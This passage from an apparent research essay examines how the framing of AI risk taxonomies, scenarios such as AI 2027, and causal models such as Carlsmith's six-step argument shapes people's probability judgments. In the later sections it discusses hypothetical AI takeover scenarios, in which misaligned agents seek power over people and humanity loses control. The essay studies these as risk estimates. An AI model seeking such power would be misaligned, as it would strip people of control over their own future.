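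On this account, readers infer importance from how a list is divided, and this is sometimes reasonable. A government agency that gives biological weapons their own entry probably does consider them important. But the inference can be wrong when the divisions have other origins, as they do in the MIT repository. Someone who sees six subdomains under one heading and two under another could easily conclude that experts think the first matters more.

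### How well the results replicate

Unlike many psychology findings from the early 2000s, partition dependence has mostly replicated in larger samples, though with smaller effects.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four experiments by Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) on how people guess probabilities when they know very little. Someone who hears about ten unknown candidates, for example, may give each a one-in-ten chance of winning. Fox and Rottenstreich found that the wording of a question could change how many equal parts people divided the probability into. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, yes and no, and so a probability of one half. Asking whether the week's hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities, and so a probability of one seventh. In their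 first experiment, which had three such questions, 49% of answers matched the many-way split under the second type of wording, against 19% under the first.

Ding and Feldman repeated the experiments with 603 Americans; the originals had between 42 and 144 participants each. They judged the replication mostly successful, though the effects were weaker than in 2003. People's estimates shifted with the wording in most scenarios, including one about a job applicant with a letter of recommendation, where participants had some relevant information.

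One of the three questions in the first experiment gave no consistent support, and neither did the only experiment about decisions, in which people chose between two options and some received a real reward. In 2003, 23% had chosen the riskier option under the wording that suggested two possibilities, compared with 11% under the other wording. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring effects on actions from effects on estimates, though Tannenbaum and colleagues also used real prizes and found large effects with a different kind of grouping.

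The record for Fox, Ratner and Lieb's work on allocation is similar. Reichelson and colleagues repeated the candy experiment with children and adults and found no evidence that the bowls mattered. Li and Feldman then replicated the original results with 607 people, though the effects were smaller, and expertise did not reduce them. This fits with earlier work by Feng and colleagues, described by Ding and Feldman, on choosing job applicants. When candidates were grouped by gender, nationality or university, people chose a more varied set on that attribute. Experienced human resources professionals did this too.

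### When splitting makes a risk look smaller

Splitting a risk into parts can raise or lower its apparent importance, depending on the parts. Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that unpacking a category into a few atypical examples can lower its judged probability. A person who reads "disease" thinks of common diseases, but someone who reads a few rare ones followed by "or any other disease" may keep thinking of those. Similarly, an AI risk list that illustrated "cyberattacks" with attacks on satellites and pacemakers could leave readers less worried than the word alone would.

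Numbers can have a similar effect. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told 390 online participants that everyone had a 58% chance of getting an infection from a flea bite. Some participants read about one kind of flea, others read the names of seven kinds that carried the infection, and a third group read the same seven names, each with a percentage (such as 8%), adding up to 58%. All participants then rated how likely the infection was, from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely".

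People who saw the separate percentages rated the infection as less likely, even though they had read the correct total. Merely naming the causes didn't have this effect. Karmarkar and Kupor propose that people combine the small numbers in a way closer to averaging than to adding. In later experiments, adding a single low-probability cause lowered people's ratings, even when it raised the true total.

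The results don't contradict each other, because Karmarkar and Kupor's participants rated how likely the infection felt, whereas Hill's planners and Redelmeier's physicians had to produce their own numbers. They suggest that a list that could alarm readers without probabilities could reassure them if it gave a small probability beside each entry. Publishing the total as well might not prevent that reassurance, since Karmarkar and Kupor's participants could see the total.

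Averaging may also affect how people judge merged categories. In *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, Carlson and Yates (1989) found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, which can't be true. A heading such as "phishing or engineered pandemics" might therefore seem less likely than phishing alone, because people average in the lower likelihood of engineered pandemics.

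### What this predicts for a list of 24 AI risks

The MIT repository's taxonomy is a good test case because it divides the same risks into seven domains and again into 24 subdomains. A funder who split money evenly among the domains would give 14% to AI system safety and 14% to misinformation. An even split among the subdomains would give AI system safety 25% and misinformation 8%, because AI system safety has six subdomains and misinformation has two. Real funders have opinions about the risks, so they wouldn't divide money evenly. But if they start from an even split and adjust too little, as people seem to do in the experiments, those who work with the longer list should give AI system safety a larger share.

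An omitted risk would probably lose most of its share of attention, even if the list included a line for "other risks". If four of the 24 subdomains would together have received 20% of the attention and were deleted, then, based on the car experiment, the "other" line might gain 3 to 8 percentage points and the remaining 20 subdomains would take the rest. These figures are a crude extrapolation from students and mechanics, but the direction of the effect is probably right.

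The way people record their answers also matters. In the car experiment the answers had to add up to 100, so when splitting a branch raised its share, the shares of the others fell. If experts score each of the 24 subdomains from 1 to 5, raising one score doesn't lower another, so splitting should distort the individual scores less. But adding up the scores within each domain would favor the domains with the most subdomains. If experts instead gave each subdomain a probability, the total would probably be far higher than their estimate for the whole, as it was for the lost hunter. Ranking the subdomains by these probabilities would be safer than adding them if all were inflated by about the same amount, but those with vivid or familiar names might well be inflated more.

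The participants in these studies were students, mechanics, physicians, search planners, online workers and human resources staff, and none were AI funders or regulators. Most of them judged quickly and alone, on problems they would never see again. People who award grants or write rules can take months. They read evidence, argue with colleagues and hear from lobbyists, and any of these could outweigh the effect of a heading.

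There is also reason to expect larger effects with AI, because people fall back on splitting probability evenly across the listed categories when they have little else to go on. A mechanic has seen hundreds of dead batteries, but no one has seen an AI system cause a catastrophe, so an expert estimating the probability of one has much less experience to weigh against the layout of the list.

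## Experiments on detailed scenarios and vivid risks

A blackout caused by hackers with a stolen AI model can't be more likely than a blackout, because every successful attack of this kind is also a blackout. The same holds for any two events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

This is the *conjunction rule*, and it applies to every detail in a scenario. If a story needs 20 things to happen, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 12% chance. At 80% each, the chance is about 1%.

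But details also make a story more convincing, because they supply motives and explain how one event leads to the next. A reader who judges a scenario by how convincing it sounds may think it more likely with each added detail, even though its probability has fallen.

People find the probability of combined events hard to judge even without a story. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, showed participants sets of three spinners and asked how likely it was that all three arrows would stop in the black. If the black areas cover 60%, 35% and 71% of the spinners, the answer is about 15%. The combination can't be more likely than its least likely part, but fewer than half of the participants consistently kept their estimates within that limit. Fischhoff also describes an earlier experiment by Paul Slovic, in which people were much keener on a bet that needed four fairly likely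 events than on one with the same chance of paying off that needed a single unlikely event.

### The conjunction fallacy

Tversky and Kahneman reported the best-known experiments on the subject in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one, they described a woman named Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cares deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The longer description can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it.

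Tversky and Kahneman called this error the *conjunction fallacy*. They argued that people often judge probability by how well a description fits their picture of a person or situation. Feminism fits Linda and working in a bank does not, so mentioning feminism improves the fit.

Adding a cause or motive can have the same effect, which matters more for scenarios. In another experiment, students read about Mr. P., an importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation. In one group, 23% ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the possibility was that he had killed an employee to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% of a second group did so. The version with the motive is less probable because it excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence.

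The experiment most relevant to AI scenarios took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability of an event in 1983, and another estimated the probability of the same event together with a possible cause. Students did a similar exercise.

| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged | Event alone | Event and cause |
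| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US and Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers. The estimate for the more detailed version of the diplomatic crisis was more than three times as high.

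Since different people judged the two versions, none of the forecasters contradicted themselves, and the experiment can't show which group was further from the truth. The forecasters who read about Poland may have been swayed by a good story and estimated too high. Or those who read only about the diplomatic crisis may have estimated too low because they didn't think of Poland. The second explanation resembles the unpacking effect, in which naming specific causes raises an estimate. If it is right, a scenario can correct a judgment as well as distort it, by drawing attention to a cause that people had overlooked.

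### Objections to the experiments

Participants may have understood the questions differently from the researchers, for instance by taking "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the statement. The error became less common, but 57% of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely.

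Physicians made the same kind of mistake when they ranked the symptoms a patient might have. On average, 91% of them ranked a combination of a typical and an unusual symptom as more likely than the unusual symptom. When the researchers asked 62 of them how they had read the question, 60 had understood that the patient could have other symptoms too.

Another possibility is that people take "probable" to mean something closer to "plausible". So the researchers offered students a bet that didn't use the word. The students could win $25 if a sequence of their choice came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence looks more typical of a mostly green die, but it contains the shorter one, so it can't come up more often.

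These are good answers to the claim that the whole effect is a misunderstanding, but they don't show how often people make the mistake in ordinary life. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had designed their problems to produce it.

The error also becomes much rarer when people think about numbers of cases. In one version of a question about a health survey, students estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of students made it higher. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made the error. Among students who also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55, 11% did. Gerd Gigerenzer and other critics later used such results to argue that people reason far better about frequencies than about the chance of a single event.

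A survey about an AI scenario could ask for numbers out of 100, and it could also ask people to estimate each step before the whole scenario. Asking for numbers out of 100 might improve answers less than it did for heart attacks, because it is harder to imagine 100 cases of an event that has never happened.

Statistical training reduces this error in some conditions. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% made it when they could compare the two statements about Linda directly. But when people saw only one of the statements, those with training did no better than those without. Readers of a scenario also usually see it alone, without the bare outcome to compare it with.

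### Dramatic causes of death

Detailed scenarios are usually vivid, and many people believe that vivid dangers get more attention than they deserve. Much of the evidence for this goes back to *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). The study asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, which cause of death in each of 106 pairs was more likely to kill an American. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose them. Only about three in ten in each group knew that suicide was more common than homicide.

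In another experiment, students learned the annual death toll from one cause and estimated the tolls for 40 others. They thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. Telling people about these biases and asking them to avoid such errors did not help.

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the news was partly responsible. Slovic and colleagues described a related study of two American newspapers, which ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People gave higher estimates for the causes of death that got more coverage. But Slovic and colleagues pointed out that newspapers might be following their readers' opinions instead of shaping them.

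Later evidence supports the claim about newspapers better than the claim about readers. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the 1978 data together with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, that had measured both media coverage and people's estimates. In all three, the media overreported dramatic causes of death relative to how many people they killed. But people overestimated dramatic causes and underestimated undramatic ones only in the 1978 data. Together, the three studies gave moderate evidence that drama made no difference to people's estimates. Most of the other studies Pachur found, which measured only people's estimates, didn't show the bias either.

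Pachur compared how people ranked the causes, so the analysis could miss errors in how large they thought each one was. It also does not establish whether news coverage affects how much people worry.

The best predictor of people's estimates was how many deaths from each cause they could recall among people they knew, not media coverage. This suggests that people can discount dramatic news when they have better evidence. They have no personal experience of AI catastrophes, so stories may influence their estimates of AI risk more than their estimates of deaths from strokes or tornadoes.

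Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed experiments on vivid presentation in 1982 and found little evidence that vivid information influences judgments more than the same information in a duller form. People may notice and remember a vivid account without finding it more persuasive.

An experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) fits their conclusion. The researchers gave 718 Americans articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of the versions described the systems in human terms, such as saying that they "think", and half described the same facts more mechanically. The livelier, humanlike wording made almost no difference to people's views on AI, including whether humans might lose control of it.

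### Imagining an outcome

Imagining an event seems to affect how likely people think it is more reliably than reading a lively description of it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and they then thought that candidate more likely to win. But the event has to be easy to imagine. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues found that people who imagined having a disease with familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who imagined vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought it less likely. By the same logic, a workshop on the gradual loss of human influence to AI might leave participants less worried if they struggled to picture it.

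In two experiments reported in *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had some participants write stories about their own lives with help from an AI system. In the first experiment (1,007 people), cuts to training grants had left the participant waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist. The story in the second (894 people) was about a cyberattack on satellites. Other participants read an expert-written story on the same issue or wrote with the AI system about something unrelated.

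Writing a personal story made the issue feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The effects on policy views were less consistent. Compared with reading the expert's story, writing a personal one raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations but support for science funding by only 0.16. The personal story's effect on support for science funding was not statistically significant when compared with unrelated writing.

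The science experiment isn't a clean test of personalisation, because the expert's story was about a girl whose cancer was cured, not a delayed appointment. Neither experiment measured how likely people thought the events were. But a risk can evidently feel much closer to people without much changing what they want the government to do about it.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The well-known scenario *AI 2027* has been a public test of some of these ideas. AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, published it in April 2025. It tells the story of a leading AI company in chronological order, with a dashboard of statistics that changes as the reader scrolls. In one of its two endings, companies and governments race ahead and lose control to AI, while in the other, the developers slow down and keep control.

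*AI 2027* grew out of a forecast Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who didn't know the forecast's date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, also worked on *AI 2027*, so this is not an independent assessment. The group described itself as highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare".

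The later revisions show how easily readers can mistake a story for a forecast. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s rather than in 2027. But Kokotajlo wrote that the group's expected dates were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario, and were now "a bit longer still". The group then issued a correction, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, saying it had never been confident that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) would arrive in 2027.

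But the expected dates soon moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A few months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At that pace, an event two years into the scenario would take 2.2 to 2.9 years to arrive.

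The group judges that the story has been roughly right so far about the speed of progress. That doesn't make the rest of it likely, because whether humans keep control depends on many later steps. The revisions do show a problem with telling one story, which has to put each event at a particular time even though the group had a range of dates in mind. This story also had a year in its title, so someone who read only the headline in January could conclude that the group had been confident and wrong.

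### One story or several

Tversky and Kahneman warned against using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, but they thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible. *AI 2027* makes a similar case for scenarios, saying that trying to paint the whole picture revealed questions and connections that had gone unnoticed.

Someone writing a list can include "mass unemployment" and "overreliance on unreliable AI" without saying whether both could happen in the same year. Someone writing a scenario has to decide, and also has to work out who controls the AI at each point and what everyone else is doing. These details help people prepare for decisions. For example, an official who reads that a company has discovered a dangerous flaw in its model can ask who the company would have to tell, and may find that nobody knows. The question is useful even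 if the scenario has only a 1% chance of happening. This is a good reason for the EU code to require scenarios for every risk a company identifies, provided that the company doesn't judge how likely a scenario is by how plausible it seems.

A single story can also make a danger look smaller than it is. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that scenarios make outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps seem more probable relative to outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. Careful plans usually fail in one of many unlikely ways. Suppose there are 30 independent routes to an AI disaster, each with a 1% chance. The chance of at least one is 26%. Someone who reads a detailed account of one route, and correctly judges it to be very unlikely, might dismiss the whole danger.

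Several contrasting stories make that mistake less tempting. In the OECD's four scenarios for 2030, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, whereas *AI 2027* largely settles the pace of progress in advance. The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same early history, so they are little help in deciding what to do if progress stalls. They are more useful for comparing what companies and governments might do once AI is very capable.

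A set of scenarios can still mislead people about probabilities. Readers who judge each scenario separately might give estimates that add up to far more than 100%, as the Tel Aviv physicians did. Asking them to divide 100% among the scenarios and "none of these" would prevent this, but they would probably give "none of these" too little, as people did with the fault trees.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

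Critics of human extinction scenarios often worry more about distraction than about inflated probabilities. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future "AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. If extinction stories do distract from present harms, people who read them should become less concerned about bias, misinformation and job losses.

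Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. Each person took part in only one experiment, and the researchers balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

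Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, another's described its immediate harms, and a third's described its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

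Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed these ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
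| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

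Only one of the ratings for immediate harms fell, whereas the ratings should have fallen generally if the headlines had distracted people. That drop narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in the larger third study. Whichever headlines they had read, participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They expected the two kinds of harm to have about equal impact.

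This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or deepfakes. It is weaker evidence about detailed scenarios, because five headlines contain no characters and very little plot. Hoes and Gilardi also realised after the first study that its question about what AI could cause probably mixed up likelihood and impact, so they measured the two separately in the later studies.

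A more serious limit is that participants could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a funder with a fixed budget has to cut spending on one risk to spend more on another.

### Newer experiments on AI risk

Longer texts can change people's views of AI in a single sitting. As a check on their main experiment, Hou and colleagues had another 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on who is responsible for harm hardly changed, but the results were inconclusive on the AI system's own responsibility and on whether humans might lose control of AI.

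This part of the study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the articles from the effect of answering a survey twice. The result on safety testing is weaker than the result on society because the safety testing questions changed between the two surveys, while the question about society stayed the same.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger shift among people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. This study also had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend an event about AI risk may be unusually open to persuasion.

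Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health may worry the public more than vivid stories about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that they do, and that communication built around extinction has not led to sustained public action. They think one reason is that people can't connect extinction stories with their own lives. That fits the experiments with personal stories, in which a future felt closer to participants when they were in it.

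### From public concern to professional priorities

Most of these participants were members of the public, who don't choose which AI models to test or which research to fund. Professionals usually know more about the subject, and knowledge seems to weaken a story's effect. In the science-funding experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, the effect on policy views was close to zero among people already familiar with the issue.

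The forecasters in Istanbul and the physicians showed that knowledge doesn't protect professionals from every error. Stories can also influence professionals by giving them something to talk about. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar observed that popular books about superintelligence contain wonderful stories that make the subject easy to discuss, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. A topic that is easy to discuss may get onto more agendas even if nobody has raised their estimate of its probability.

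Evidence about institutions is thinner and more disputed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that attention to immediate harms has not fallen as discussion of existential risk has grown, and has sometimes increased. But even if both receive more attention, one could still take money or staff that would otherwise have gone to the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible. The review accepts the survey results as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention unresolved.

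## Causal models of how AI could cause harm

Causal pathway models of AI risk set out the steps between a source of danger and a harm, so readers can see where to intervene. They range from simple flowcharts to simulations that combine thousands of estimates. Some also give each step a probability, which helps readers compare remedies. But the modeler has to choose which steps to include, and for AI most of the probabilities come from judgment rather than records.

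### Drawing one pathway

Chin applied the method, which uses no probabilities, to six risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and conflict between countries.

Chin first labels each risk on seven dimensions. The labels record whether anyone intends the harm, whether it comes from what AI does well or badly, whether humans or AI systems cause it, and whether it takes one agent or several. They also record whether the causes feed back on one another, whether the harm reaches outsiders, and whether it is direct or a knock-on effect. Chin then identifies the hazard, event and consequence, draws a flowchart of an example scenario, and marks where someone could intervene. Finally, Chin draws a comparison with a historical event.

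The flowchart is more useful than the labels. CBRN weapons and cyberattacks get the same label on six of the seven dimensions, but vaccines help only with CBRN weapons and software repairs only with cyberattacks. The labels are also subjective, as Chin acknowledges. For gradual loss of control, two of the seven labels in the paper's summary table differ from those in its text.

Loss of control shows what a pathway adds. The EU code lists it as a single risk, while Chin splits it into two that call for nearly opposite remedies. In the sudden version, a superintelligent AI acts against people, who would by then have little chance of stopping it. Most measures therefore come early, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research.

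The gradual version goes roughly like this:

1. Companies build AI that is good at many tasks.
2. Its use spreads through the economy.
3. It replaces people in jobs that used to support them.
4. People can no longer afford basic necessities.
5. They lose control over their own lives.

Few people would want to prevent the first step, because capable AI has large benefits. Chin therefore aims most of the measures at later steps, by managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's social and economic needs. For example, an income that doesn't depend on wages would break the link between steps 3 and 4, and a government could provide one, though an AI company couldn't. Someone who saw only "loss of control" on a list would probably think of model tests and off switches, and might never consider economic policy.

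Chin compares this pathway to the Flash Crash of May 2010, when interacting trading algorithms helped wipe almost $1 trillion off the US stock market, which recovered within half an hour. The shift to automated trading had taken years, so the crash shows that slow adoption can end in sudden failure. It is weak evidence for the rest of the pathway because nobody lost their autonomy.

Without probabilities, the flowchart also can't show whether income support would reduce the risk more than slower adoption would.

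### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to find the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core and to estimate how likely each one is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns the method into a workbook for assessing AI systems. The method had to change because a neural network can't be divided into parts with known failure rates, as a power grid can, and an AI system may fail in ways that nobody has listed.

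An assessment has six main steps:

1. Assessors pick one aspect of the system from a taxonomy. The taxonomy covers the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and surroundings, and the parts of society it could affect.
2. They imagine that aspect at its highest plausible level, hold everything else constant, and look for harms that become possible.
3. They write out a pathway from the aspect to a harm.
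4. They rate the harm's severity on six levels and its likelihood on nine.
5. They use a table to convert the two ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9.
6. If they disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate that still seems reasonable.

The likelihood levels are deliberately broad. The top level covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the bottom level covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. Broad levels suit events with no track record, for which a figure like 3.7% would be falsely precise.

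Each pathway also includes how a harm spreads or grows. In one example from Wisakanto and colleagues, an AI system that helps with diagnoses is biased against a group of patients. The errors add up as more people use it. Other hospitals adopt similar models, so the same patients do badly wherever they go, and doctors adapt their practice to the systems. The result is a public health problem, even if no single wrong diagnosis would have looked like one. An entry called "biased diagnoses" wouldn't distinguish between a fault in one hospital and the same fault in all of them. The pathway suggests an extra remedy, keeping hospitals from all depending on similar models.

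Although the method produces pathways, it starts from a list. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let the list's categories overlap because they care more about coverage than strict separation. The summary shows the highest risk level rather than a total, so double counting does little damage, but the summary also misses how risks accumulate. If a system creates ten independent risks, each with a 0.5% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9%, while the summary still shows the level for 0.5%. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice the accumulation.

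There is little evidence yet on how well the workbook performs. Experts who reviewed it liked how it breaks scenarios into parts, but it was still an alpha version in early user testing, and Wisakanto and colleagues had yet to publish case studies. The researchers did not test whether two teams assessing the same model would reach similar results, which matters a lot because the method depends heavily on judgment.

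### Carlsmith's six steps

To find the probability of a whole pathway, an assessor can estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and then multiply. For three steps, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The best-known use of this rule for AI is Joe Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?", which he wrote in 2021 as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction. Carlsmith broke the catastrophe into six steps, all by 2070:

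| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of getting this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building powerful AI agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 13.5% |
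| The problem grows until humanity has lost its power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The steps don't have to be independent. The 40% in the fifth row is the chance that AI disempowers humanity once the first four steps have happened, not the overall chance that it does.

The total is sensitive to small changes in the estimates for each step. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises it to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Reasonable people could easily disagree by ten points about events that may be decades away.

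According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later. Changing only a few steps can produce a revision of about this size. For example, someone who thinks progress since 2021 has settled the first two steps can set both to 100%, raising the total to 9.9%.

Splitting the argument into steps also shows where people disagree. The forecasting company Good Judgment recruited superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, to review Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith shared each forecaster's probabilities for the steps in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. A single overall estimate from each forecaster would have shown that they disagreed with Carlsmith, but not which step they disagreed about.

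### Do long chains make risks look too small?

Some critics think a chain like Carlsmith's almost always gives too low a probability, an error they call the multiple-stage fallacy. A popular example is from 2015, when the election forecaster Nate Silver named six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. Assuming a 50% chance of clearing each one, Silver put Trump's overall chance at about 2%, and Trump won. One outcome can't prove that the estimate was bad, but a candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably stronger than anyone thought and should have better than even odds at the sixth.

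In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter who thought 5% was much too low guessed that this fallacy was the main methodological reason for the disagreement, and noted that Carlsmith had mentioned the problem himself.

People can make this mistake with Carlsmith's chain if they don't fully imagine the earlier steps. By the fifth row, misaligned AI agents are already seeking power in high-impact ways. That means developers failed to align them and people used them anyway, and both failures make it more likely that people will fail to contain the problem. People may also hesitate to assign very high probabilities. A forecaster who gives 90% to each of six steps they consider almost certain ends up with a combined probability of only 53%.

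In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, called the report clear, extensive and well-reasoned. But he put the risk at 77% or more, about 15 times Carlsmith's figure. He used three broad steps, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%.

Soares's estimate differs from Carlsmith's partly because Soares expected alignment to be harder and society to respond badly to warnings. Using fewer steps doesn't explain the gap by itself, because merging rows in Carlsmith's table leaves the total at 5.1% unless it leads someone to revise the probabilities.

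He also objected that the chain should end in survival, because survival requires many things to go right. If six things must go right and each has an 80% chance, humanity's chance of survival is only 26%. So a forecaster who avoids extreme probabilities will get a low risk from a chain that ends in catastrophe and a high risk from one that ends in safety.

Defenders of long chains can reply that the multiplication is correct, so the objection applies to careless estimates, not the method. A forecaster can check for the problem by estimating the overall probability directly, building a second chain that ends in safety, and investigating any inconsistency between the results.

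People can also overestimate how likely a story is. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters rated a diplomatic crisis as more likely when its description included a cause. Someone who judged Carlsmith's story as a whole might overestimate its probability in the same way. Going through it step by step would then rightly lower the estimate.

Explicit steps also help people catch misunderstandings. Carlsmith's 80% is the chance of strong incentives to build systems with a specific combination of abilities. One critic took it to be the chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI, and another reader could point out the mistake because Carlsmith had defined the step. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns the argument into an interactive probabilistic model, also argues that explicit models help people on different sides communicate.

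An experiment could help settle the dispute by giving the same event to randomly chosen groups in two steps or in six, whereas checking Carlsmith's answer could mean waiting until 2070. The results would matter for the choice of format, because splitting a risk into *alternative* causes usually raises the total estimate, as it did for the lost hunter, while splitting it into *successive* steps may lower it. The evidence that successive steps lower estimates is much weaker and consists mostly of examples that critics have picked.

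### A quantified model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, led one of the first attempts to put numbers on a whole set of AI pathways. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model has the same basic structure:

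Expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate an attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues divided it into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods with 14 broad categories. They asked experts to estimate the chance of each stage succeeding, assuming the previous one had. An attack succeeds only if every included stage does, so these chances multiply, as in Carlsmith's argument. Murray and colleagues sometimes left out the stage of evading defenses to avoid double counting, because other stages already included it.

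The structure shows how modest changes compound. If AI raised each of the four factors by 30%, the expected loss would almost triple.

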